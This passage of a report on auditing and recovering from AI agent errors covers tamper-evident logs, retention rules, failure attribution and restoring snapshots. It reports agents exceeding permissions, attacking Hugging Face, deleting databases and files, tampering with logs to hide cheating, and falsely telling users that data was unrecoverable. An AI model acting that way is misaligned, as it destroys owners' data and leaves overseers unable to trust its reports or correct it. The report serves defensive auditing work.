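An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 132 for the second entry, but the stored hash is 292. The mismatch exposes the edit. Removing the second entry would also cause a mismatch, because the third entry's hash depends on it.

The chain does not expose everything:

- **Events that nobody logged.** A chain of three entries is valid even if the agent took four actions.
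- **A missing end.** Anyone who deletes the third entry leaves a valid chain of two entries ending in 292.
- **A recalculated chain.** Whoever controls the log can change the second amount, replace the later hashes with 132 and 459, and leave no mismatch.

If the firm sends the number of entries and the latest hash to its outside auditor every hour, a shortened or recalculated chain will no longer match the auditor's copy. Someone could still alter entries made since the last copy, so more frequent copies leave less of the log exposed.

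Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, a log that only accepts new entries, a hash chain, and a log with digital signatures. A signature lets an outsider check who vouched for an entry, but it does not help if the person rewriting the log also holds the signing key.

The separate copy also matters when the agent itself is the threat. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on an internal server, and an agent with such rights over its own log could erase the record of its mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia's design keeps the agent away from the log but assumes that the harness and its operator are trustworthy. It also does not solve the problems of actions through channels that the harness does not record and floods of events that overwhelm the harness.

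### When a setting turns off the log

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap that a hash chain would not have prevented. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a flag meant for internal use disabled the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The flag was active on platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. It also disabled the recording of flagged traffic, so that traffic was never reviewed.

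The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. In February 2026, during the gap, Anthropic published a risk report rating the danger from its models as very low. It has since raised that rating to low.

Because the raw transcripts survived, Anthropic was able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to reread every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have other gaps of this kind.

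The missing filter records could have meant either that contractors had asked nothing dangerous or that the filter had never run. A daily comparison of the number of exchanges with the number of filter decisions would probably have revealed the problem within a day, because the platforms had many exchanges and no decisions. The comparison has to run separately from the filter, or the same setting could disable both. The system should also record any change to a logging setting in a log that the setting does not control.

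thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) remarks on how long such mistakes last and at what scale. It also quotes Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyze them. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

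### Storage and privacy

The basic entries are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, the average record was 524 bytes, and writing one took between 12 and 82 millionths of a second, depending on the transfer. At that size, an agent that creates 5,000 records a day would produce less than a gigabyte a year.

Copies of what the agent read take up a lot of storage. If the agent works through a screen, the audit trail may need a screenshot of each step, and a thousand screenshots can fill hundreds of megabytes or more. The harness often cannot retake a screenshot later because the page has changed, so the firm must keep the original if it wants anyone to be able to check what the agent saw.

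Privacy is the harder constraint. A complete log of a customer-service agent's work contains customers' names, complaints and perhaps medical details, which makes the log a target for thieves. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for its purpose, and lets organizations keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but offer no tested way to resolve it.

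One partial solution is to store full texts in a separate, restricted archive and put only their hashes in the chain. The firm can then erase a customer's text without breaking the chain, because the hash remains. Someone could easily work out a name or phone number from an ordinary hash by trying likely values, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest *keyed hashes*, which nobody can check guesses against without a secret key. But once a text is erased, an investigator can no longer see what the agent read. A firm that erases texts early should at least keep the values before and after each change, since repairs depend on them.

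### How long the law requires logs

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organizations that use these systems.

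The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Under those dates, the six-month minimum does not yet apply to anyone.

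The Act also does not specify most of what a log must contain. Article 12 lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The Act probably would not require the invoice agent to keep logs, because it does not list bookkeeping as a high-risk use. Tax and accounting laws generally require a firm to keep its invoices and ledgers for years, but those records do not necessarily include what an agent read or who authorized it.

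Other rules set similar retention periods. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires twelve months of audit logs, with the latest three immediately available.

Keeping logs for six months is too short for some errors that companies have already found, including the January intrusion that Anthropic discovered in August. Suppose an agent makes an error on January 10, and the firm, which deletes log entries after six months, finds it on August 10. The oldest surviving entry is from February 10. If the error was a single action, such as changing one supplier's bank details, its entry is gone. If the agent repeated the error every day, the log is missing only the first month. The firm might then conclude that the error began around February 10 and report a latency of six months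 instead of seven.

A retention period has to cover the longest detection delay the firm wants to be able to investigate, plus the time the investigation takes. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the source messages for anything an agent saves to its long-term memory for as long as the memory exists, because an old mistake can influence a new action at any time. The firm should also suspend deletion as soon as someone suspects an error, or the oldest evidence may be deleted during the investigation.

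## Tracing an error back to its cause

An investigator has to trace the log backward from the symptom to the error's onset and cause, and forward from the onset to everything the error affected. In the invoice case, the accountant starts on Wednesday with one odd invoice. She traces it back to Monday's first wrong booking, which was caused by the supplier's new template and the missing rule about "kr". From that booking she works forward to the other affected entries, the 31 payments and the forecast that the bank has. She should also check other suppliers who write "kr", because the same fault may have caused separate errors there.

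If an investigator thinks the errors began on Tuesday when they began on Monday, Monday's entries stay wrong after the repair. The agent will also make the same mistake with the next invoice if she corrects the entries without finding the missing rule that caused the errors.

### The earliest wrong state and the decisive step

Most research on this problem looks for the decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual test, in which a step is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step's action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and everything after it done correctly. If several steps pass the test, the earliest one counts.

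The decisive step can come well after the state first goes wrong. Suppose an agent has to book a refundable hotel room for at most €180. At step 2 it notes the limit as €150, at step 6 it picks a non-refundable room for €120, and at step 9 it pays. The state first goes wrong at step 2, but the decisive step is step 6, because the room is below both limits and correcting the noted limit would not have helped.

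An operator needs to find both. Step 6 has to change for the next booking to succeed. But if the agent saved the €150 limit to the customer's profile at step 2, that entry is still wrong and could spoil a later booking.

### How well models find the decisive step

The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three initial methods identified 14.2% of the decisive steps. They add that models also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, another collection of human-annotated runs.

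*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the best result on Who&When so far, 52.7%, using a method that maps how information moves through a run. A language model links each step to the later steps that used its content. It then lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces their sources and effects along these links, and judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

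In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. Another compared the two lists at step 16 but left out *Demon Slayer*, so the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The ranking from step 12 included the film, so the decisive error was at step 16.

Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with simpler methods that used the same model, GLM-5.2:

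| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Read step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

Reading the whole run at once picked a step next to the correct one in 29% of runs. DeFA's advantage is therefore modest for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but an automatic repair that restarts the run from the decisive step needs the exact answer. The last column also makes every method look better than it is, because a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven steps, and Qi and colleagues report that 126 of the 184 runs average fewer than nine.

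Some commercial models come close to DeFA with a simple prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of short runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of long ones, the best result in each group. The percentages imply only 28 long runs, so a different result on one run would change Claude's figure by over three points.

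Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models encode more about the failing step than their answers reveal. When asked directly, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations identified it in 47.6%. However, the classifier was trained on labeled failures and the model was not, so that training may explain some of the gap.

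Some apparent mistakes on Who&When may be problems with the labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take considerable expertise. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, so they knew the decisive step in advance (*ReCast*, 2026).

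On 300 of those runs, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3%, and reading the whole run at once found it in 69.7%. Planted errors may be easier to find than errors that arise from an agent's own reasoning. DeFA was much worse at classifying errors than at locating them, and identified the right type, such as a hallucination or a wrong tool parameter, in only 41% of the runs.

### Why long runs are harder

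A failed run usually contains many errors that did not cause the failure. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, nearly eight per run. One error in each run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and 104 lasted until the end of the run. The remaining 22 were never corrected but did no harm. In one example, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the count.

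An investigator with a perfect list of errors therefore still has to work out which one was decisive, and in a run with eight errors a random pick would be right one time in eight. Anyone repairing stored data also has to check whether each of the 104 lasting errors left something wrong behind, regardless of which step was decisive.

Qi and colleagues' method accepts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong statement and the instruction or observation that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent later corrected the error and whether any effect remained at the end. Across seven sets of runs, it found the exact decisive step in an average of 34.1% of runs, only slightly more than the 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a direct prompt.

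Accuracy fell steeply on long runs. The method found the decisive step in 52.8% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 24.4% of coding runs, which averaged 120. Gemini's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 17.4%. The two sets also differ in subject, but Qi and colleagues saw the same decline with length within older benchmarks. Human annotators also agreed less on the coding runs, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.91 on the customer-service runs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

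The decisive step in these runs often came in the middle or later, because the agents gathered information before making any important decision. An investigator therefore can't assume that the cause lies near the start. Errors in Wang and colleagues' 88 runs began a median of 18% of the way through, but the tasks were different, and Wang and colleagues dated the earliest wrong state rather than the decisive step.

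Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and the same runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro read whole Who&When transcripts, it found 14.7% of the decisive steps in Deng and colleagues' test and about 35% in Qi and colleagues' test. The prompt may account for much of the difference.

### Tracing a single action

An auditor may also want to explain one action in a run that succeeded, or one detail of that action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. Asking for "the source" of the action is therefore too vague. For invoice 7731, the answer to "Why DKK?" is in the supplier's file, and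 the answer to "Who allowed the edit?" is the head of accounts.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about which policy an action rested on, where a value came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behavior. In their method, three small open models rank the earlier steps by how strongly each one affects the choice between the actual action and a version of it without the detail in question. If all three rank the same step first, the method accepts that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

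This method found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the strongest commercial model. It needs no access to the model that acted, which suits companies that rent their models. But it identifies only the visible text behind an action, not the computation inside the model. A harness that records the source of each value when the agent reads it would remove much of the need to infer sources afterward.

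### Searching millions of runs for similar errors

Investigators cannot tell from one run whether the same fault caused errors in others. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that in ten of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. It then looked for similar behavior in about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those transcripts contain nearly four million messages, too many for staff to read.

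In July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for its incidents so that it could disclose them quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. That set included the intrusion from January, so Anthropic could not have found it by examining the 141,006 runs it had selected, however carefully it did so.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two stages of the wider search that followed. An initial scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

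The initial scan cut Claude's reading by 98%. If a review by Claude cost ten cents per transcript, reading everything would cost $48 million, and reading only the flagged transcripts would cost $920,000. The scan was useful even with a huge number of false alarms. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs.

A miss in the initial scan is much more serious, because nobody looks at the transcript again. If the scan catches a share r₁ of the relevant runs and the review recognizes a share r₂ of those, the search as a whole finds

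r = r₁ × r₂

If the initial scan flags 90% of relevant runs (r₁) and the reviewer recognizes 95% of those (r₂), the search finds 85.5% of relevant runs. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise that above 90%. The initial scan should therefore flag even slightly suspicious runs, up to the number the reviewer has time to read.

Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts helps only if the errors are common. Suppose Anthropic had read 10,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts and found no incidents. Statistically, up to about three in 10,000 could still contain one, or more than 140,000 transcripts in total. Known cases, such as the four that Anthropic's search found again, are a better test of a search for rare errors.

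The scan looked for web addresses, which are a good sign that an agent reached the internet, but it could have missed an agent that deleted the wrong files on an isolated machine. Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases at least as severe as the four incidents. In October, Anthropic reported milder incidents, some of which involved websites of US government agencies.

### Rebuilding an intrusion from recovered logs

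Hugging Face, the victim, had to investigate without the transcripts that OpenAI held. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the evidence came from a computer outside both companies that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own platform's logs to connect commands with their effects.

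Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models did much of the log reading, reconstructing the timeline, listing the stolen credentials and separating real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

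Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed. Every destructive command to the cloud provider carried a setting that only simulates the action, according to Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whom the article quotes. If the log had recorded the commands without their arguments, an investigator could have mistaken those simulations for real deletions. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the hacking test.

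The reconstruction established the damage better than the cause. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not yet know which model was behind it. The count of 17,600 covers only what the company could recover. Logs on a machine that agents control are also weak evidence by themselves. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's tests tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the scorer accept cheating. Hugging Face, however, could check the recovered logs against its own.

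### How far to trust an agent's own account

Relying on an agent's written reasoning to find the cause of an error led Anthropic to a conclusion it later withdrew. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The main evidence was that Claude regularly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning.

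In September, Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

Several tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software package, contributed to this change. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model single tool results from the incident, without the preceding context, they were much more likely than the original to recognize signs of a real system. The original had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests that its stated belief about the environment did not determine its actions. When questioned later, the model admitted possible harm more readily if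 told that no outside observer would see its answers.

If Claude had only been misinformed, correcting the prompt and closing the internet connection would have been enough. The new diagnosis is a tendency to explain away evidence, which would remain after both repairs and could cause other errors. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection and the model's behavior were both causes. The company searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single source.

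Outsiders would need extensive access to check a diagnosis of an error's cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

An agent's written reasoning is still useful for finding explanations to test, but it is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

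An operator can test an agent's explanation by rerunning the task with one thing changed. Suppose the invoice agent's explanation is that it chose Danish kroner because the wholesaler has always billed in them. The ledger's record of the wholesaler's usual currency contradicts this. To test whether the abbreviation "kr" caused the error, the firm could have the agent book the same invoice 20 times in a copy of the ledger, and another 20 times with "kr" replaced by "SEK".

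If the agent chooses Danish kroner 19 times with the original invoice and never with the altered one, the ambiguous abbreviation was a cause of the error, even if the agent explains it differently. If it chooses Danish kroner equally often with both, the firm should look for another cause, perhaps a wrong note in the agent's memory. A single rerun would prove little, because the same model can act differently each time. The test works only if the firm can restore the model, harness, instructions and saved memory that the agent had on Monday morning.

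## Restoring earlier states from version histories and snapshots

To undo an error in stored data, an operator needs either a copy of the earlier state or a record from which to rebuild it. Version control, database logs and snapshots provide one or the other, but they differ in how precisely they can remove a single bad change. The newest copy is usually the best one to restore after a deletion, but after a silent error the newest copies already contain the error, so the operator needs an older one.

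### Version control

Programmers use version control to keep the history of their source code, and coding agents usually work on code kept this way. In Git, the most widely used system, a *commit* stores the state of every tracked file at one moment, along with the author, the time, a message and the hash of the previous commit, so the commits form a hash chain. Git can compare two commits and list the lines that differ.

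Suppose a project has four commits. A is correct, an agent introduces an error in B, and two programmers add good work in C and D. Git offers two ways to get rid of B:

| Command | What Git does | History afterwards | Effect on C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert B | Adds a commit E that makes the opposite of B's changes | A, B, C, D, E | Both stay |
| Reset to A | Moves the project back to A | A | Both disappear from the project |

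Reverting is usually better once other people have built on the error, and it leaves the faulty version in the history for investigators. Resetting suits an error that someone catches before there is later work to lose.

Git can revert a commit automatically only if later commits did not change the same lines. If C edited a line that B had added, reverting B causes a conflict that a person must resolve. A revert without a conflict can still break the project. Suppose B made a function return prices in cents instead of euros, and D added a web page that divides those prices by 100. Reverting B makes the page show a €20 tire at 20 cents, but Git reports no error.

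Git also records only what someone commits. If an agent overwrites a file six times between two commits, Git stores only the last of the six versions. The history normally sits in a hidden folder inside the project, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too.

### Database logs

A busy database may process thousands of changes a second, too many to copy everything each time, so most databases keep a *write-ahead log*. Before the database alters its data files, it appends a description of the change to the log. If the machine crashes halfway through, the database replays the log when it restarts and returns to a consistent state.

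The same log allows *point-in-time recovery*, in which the operator starts from a full copy of the database, the *base backup*, and the database replays the logged changes up to a chosen moment. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to PostgreSQL databases on the platform that hosted PocketOS, describes a setup that archives the whole log, makes a base backup every week and keeps the last four. A customer can return to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but not to one before the first base backup, so a customer who turns the feature on after an error cannot use it to undo that error.

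PostgreSQL's log records low-level changes to the data files in strict order. During replay, the operator can choose where to stop but can't leave out one bad transaction from the middle. Stopping just before an error made on Tuesday therefore also loses all the good work done since then.

eterDB's *Postgres with undo* advertises a version of PostgreSQL that can reverse a single transaction and leave the rest in place. According to the company, it also tracks what each transaction read, so it can find later changes that relied on the bad one. That would be very useful for silent errors, though these are a vendor's claims. A database also can't track a wrong figure after someone copies it into a spreadsheet.

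### Full and incremental snapshots

A *full snapshot* copies everything, while an *incremental snapshot* copies only what has changed since the previous one. If a 100 GB database changes by 2 GB a day, 30 daily full snapshots take up 3,000 GB, while one full snapshot and 29 incremental ones take up 158 GB. But restoring the database to its day 20 state requires the full snapshot and every increment up to that day, so a damaged increment from day 5 makes all later increments unusable. Taking occasional full snapshots limits this risk.

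Many storage systems use *copy-on-write*. A new snapshot shares all its data with the live disk, and the system keeps a separate copy of old data only when that data changes. This makes snapshots quick to create and saves space, but they may depend on the same storage as the original. Railway uses copy-on-write for its scheduled backups and warns that wiping a volume (a virtual disk) deletes all of that volume's backups.

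### A recovery after 68 hours

Suppose a bicycle-parts wholesaler has an agent enter deliveries in its stock database, and the database takes a snapshot every midnight. On Tuesday at 14:00, one supplier starts delivering parts in boxes of ten, and the agent records each box as a single piece. On Friday at 10:00, a warehouse worker notices that the shelves hold far more brake pads than the database shows, so the detection latency is 68 hours.

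The wholesaler has four recent snapshots:

| Snapshot | Hours of the error it contains | Hours of later changes it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 00:00 | 0 | 82 |
| Wednesday 00:00 | 10 | 58 |
| Thursday 00:00 | 34 | 34 |
| Friday 00:00 | 58 | 10 |

The last snapshot without wrong entries is Tuesday's, and restoring it would leave the wholesaler with 82 hours of changes to sort into good and bad. Restoring Friday's snapshot would lose ten hours of good work and keep most of the wrong entries, though it would be the right choice if the agent had instead deleted the database on Friday morning.

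The database administrator first stops the agent from entering deliveries and suspends the automatic deletion of old snapshots. She also takes a snapshot of the current state. This snapshot contains the error, but it may be the only copy of Friday morning's good changes.

Next she finds when the error began by comparing the snapshots with the suppliers' delivery notes. Tuesday's snapshot matches the notes and Wednesday's does not, so the error began on Tuesday, and the audit trail shows the time of the first wrong entry. With 30 nightly snapshots, she would need at most five comparisons if she halved the remaining range each time. Halving works only if the error stays visible once it appears. She also has to check products other than brake pads, because an earlier mistake with tires could already be in Tuesday's snapshot.

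She then restores Tuesday's snapshot to a separate copy so the business can keep working. If she has misjudged when the problem began, she loses only time. Restoring over the live data is riskier. On Railway, restoring a scheduled backup removes all newer backups, whereas point-in-time recovery creates a second database and leaves the original running. If the wholesaler has archived its log, she can restore the copy to 13:59 on Tuesday, which leaves 68 hours of changes to sort instead of 82.

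Suppose the database recorded 1,640 changes in the 82 hours:

| Changes | Number | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 280 | Good |
| Deliveries the agent entered wrongly | 45 | Bad |
| Reorder proposals that a program calculated from the wrong stock | 30 | Bad |
| All other changes after onset | 1,285 | Good |

The audit trail makes the 45 deliveries easy to find, since they all came from one agent and one supplier. The 30 proposals are harder because a different program wrote them, and she has to find out what data it used.

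She can now either add the 1,565 good changes to the clean copy or correct the 75 bad ones in the live database. Correcting 75 is less work. If the agent had spoiled most of the database, rebuilding from the clean copy would probably be easier.

Either way, she can't just copy old values back. Suppose the wholesaler had 60 brake pads on Tuesday morning. The agent entered a delivery of eight boxes of ten as eight pieces, which raised the recorded stock to 68. A customer then bought five, which reduced it to 63. The correct number is 60 + 80 − 5 = 135. Restoring the old value of 60 would erase both the delivery and the sale. Replaying the sale as "set stock to 63" would bring the error back, because 63 was calculated from a wrong number. She has to replay it as "subtract five". She can do this if the audit trail records the values before and after each change, because the difference between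 68 and 63 is the five that were sold.

Finally, she checks the result. A row count would not reveal a wrong delivery, which takes up as many rows as a correct one. ReviveDB (2026), which sells database backups, points out that row counts also miss the loss of a constraint (a rule about which values are valid) or an access policy (a rule about who may see them). The company compares each restored database with a list of the original's tables, columns, rules and permissions.

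The administrator can compare the repaired database with the snapshot she took on Friday. They should differ only in the 75 bad changes, the stock figures that depend on them and anything entered since. The final version must also include changes that arrived during the repair. She should have someone count a few shelves as well, because the comparison would miss any error that is in both databases. Restoring the database does not cancel orders the wholesaler has already sent based on the wrong stock figures, so those need to be handled separately.

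### How long to keep snapshots

This recovery was possible because the wholesaler still had a snapshot from before Tuesday afternoon. In general, an error leaves no clean snapshot if its detection latency T is longer than the retention period R. If an undetected error has the same chance of discovery every day, latency follows an *exponential distribution*, and the share of errors without a clean snapshot is

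P(T > R) = e^(−R/m)

Here m is the average latency. With an average of 10 days and snapshots that the firm keeps for 30 days, the share is e⁻³, or about 5%. Solving for R gives the retention period for any share p that the firm is willing to accept:

R = m × ln(1/p)

For p = 1%, R is 46 days, and each further halving of p adds seven days. The firm should then add one snapshot interval, because the oldest nightly snapshot may be only 29 days old when the limit is 30. It should also add the time staff need to suspend deletion after they discover an error.

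The exponential distribution probably underestimates how common long latencies are. An error that has gone undetected for a month is often somewhere nobody looks, so it is less likely than a new error to be found the next day. A lognormal distribution allows for this. The comparison below gives both distributions an average of 10 days and uses the spread Benninghoff modeled for one company's incident durations. Those were not detection latencies, so the figures are only illustrative.

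| Retention | No clean snapshot, exponential | No clean snapshot, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 37% |
| 30 days | 5% | 7% |
| 60 days | 0.2% | 2% |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The choice of distribution makes little difference at 30 days but a large one at 90. To bring the share down to 1%, the firm would need 84 days under the lognormal distribution instead of 46. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days but took at least six months to find the January intrusion, which is longer than either period.

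Keeping just a few old snapshots can cover long detection latencies. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If latency is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, 55% of errors would go undetected for more than six days, but almost none for more than three months. Restoring from an older backup leaves more changes to sort through. If a customer finds an error after 40 days, the only remaining backups from before the error are monthly, and the latest of these may predate it by 30 days. The customer then has up to 70 days of changes to sort through, and the four-week log archive doesn't reach back to the error.

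### What survived when data disappeared

Owners often notice deletions within minutes or hours, so how long copies are kept matters less than whether any survived. In the PocketOS case, which the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates to April 24, 2026, the agent found an access token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab writes that the token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens for single projects.

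The volume's backups appeared to be gone, and PocketOS's founder wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that the company's latest recoverable backup was three months old. This would explain an early statement in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) that three months of reservations were lost. The data came back two days later. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another location, whether or not customers set up their own, but does not give the age of the copy that Railway used.

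Those backups do not cover every kind of deletion. A later post by docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes a business that lost its bookings, customer data and financial records to a command run inside the database. The user asked for the same help as PocketOS. A reply on Railway's forum explained that the safeguards apply when someone deletes a volume, but here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The user had saved a copy of the database files and was trying to rebuild the data from the log. The post doesn't say that an agent ran the command, but an agent with database access could run it as easily as a person could.

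In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus while he was at lunch. Claude wrote that the files could not be restored, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026). Baude recovered them through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits the service's version history, which Claude could not reach. Without those earlier versions, synchronizing the folder would not have been enough, because a synchronization service normally copies deletions too.

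An agent had made a similar mistake about recovery in July 2025. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. An agent may not know which copies exist outside its tools, so its owner should look for them even if the agent reports that the data is gone.

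Another production database fared worse in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to a personal website's database. The agent ran a tool that needs a temporary database to compare database structures, but gave it the live one. The tool emptied the live database and rebuilt its structure from a folder of *migrations*, a version history of changes to the tables.

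The reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated migrations did not include them. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill parts of the site. The data would have been erased in any case, but a complete version history would have reproduced the structure of every table.

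One widely reported deletion probably did not involve an agent. In October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a Swedish newspaper's claim that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, which pushed the premiere into 2027.

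| Case | What was lost | What survived | Age of the copy | Could the agent delete the backups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Production database | A copy held by Railway | Not given; PocketOS's own was three months old | It made the visible ones unavailable |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables, two of them completely | Backups and other sources, in part | Not given | Not reported |
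| Television edit, October 2026 | Finished edit of a series | Raw footage | Not applicable | TV4 found no AI involvement |
| Baude, November 2026 | A year of notes and a syllabus | Dropbox's version history | Not given | No |

Published accounts rarely give the age of the recovered copy, although it determines how much work the owner has to redo.

### Copies outside the agent's permissions

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the same mistake cannot destroy the backup. Suppose a database has a 1% chance of deletion each year, and its backup has an independent 2% chance of failing when someone needs it. The chance of losing both in a given year is then 0.02%. If the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance is at least 1%, or 50 times as high. Adding more backups under the same permissions does not reduce this risk.

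A developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since removed the post and that nobody has verified it. According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, but a link between folders made the original files appear to be part of that copy. If the account is accurate, the project's local Git history could not be used to restore the files because it was deleted with them. A Git repository on another machine would have kept every commit that the developer had uploaded to it.

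An operator therefore needs at least one copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete or overwrite. The agent may still be allowed to create a new snapshot before risky work, but it should not be able to remove old ones, shorten the retention period or obtain a token that allows either. Withholding these permissions protects the backups better than a written instruction to leave them alone, since agents in several of these cases acted against their instructions.

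Keeping the copy in a separate service does not help if the same account controls both. Railway recommends regular exports that survive deletion of the whole project, but the example in its guide puts them in a storage bucket inside the same project. An agent with an account-wide token, like the one at PocketOS, could probably delete that bucket too. Railway also allows storage with another provider, which would be safer if the agent has no credentials for it.

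Railway now delays deletions for 48 hours, which gives the owner time to notice them. That is enough for a database that customers use all day, but not for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter. If the time to notice such deletions were exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, the owner would notice only 18% of them within 48 hours.

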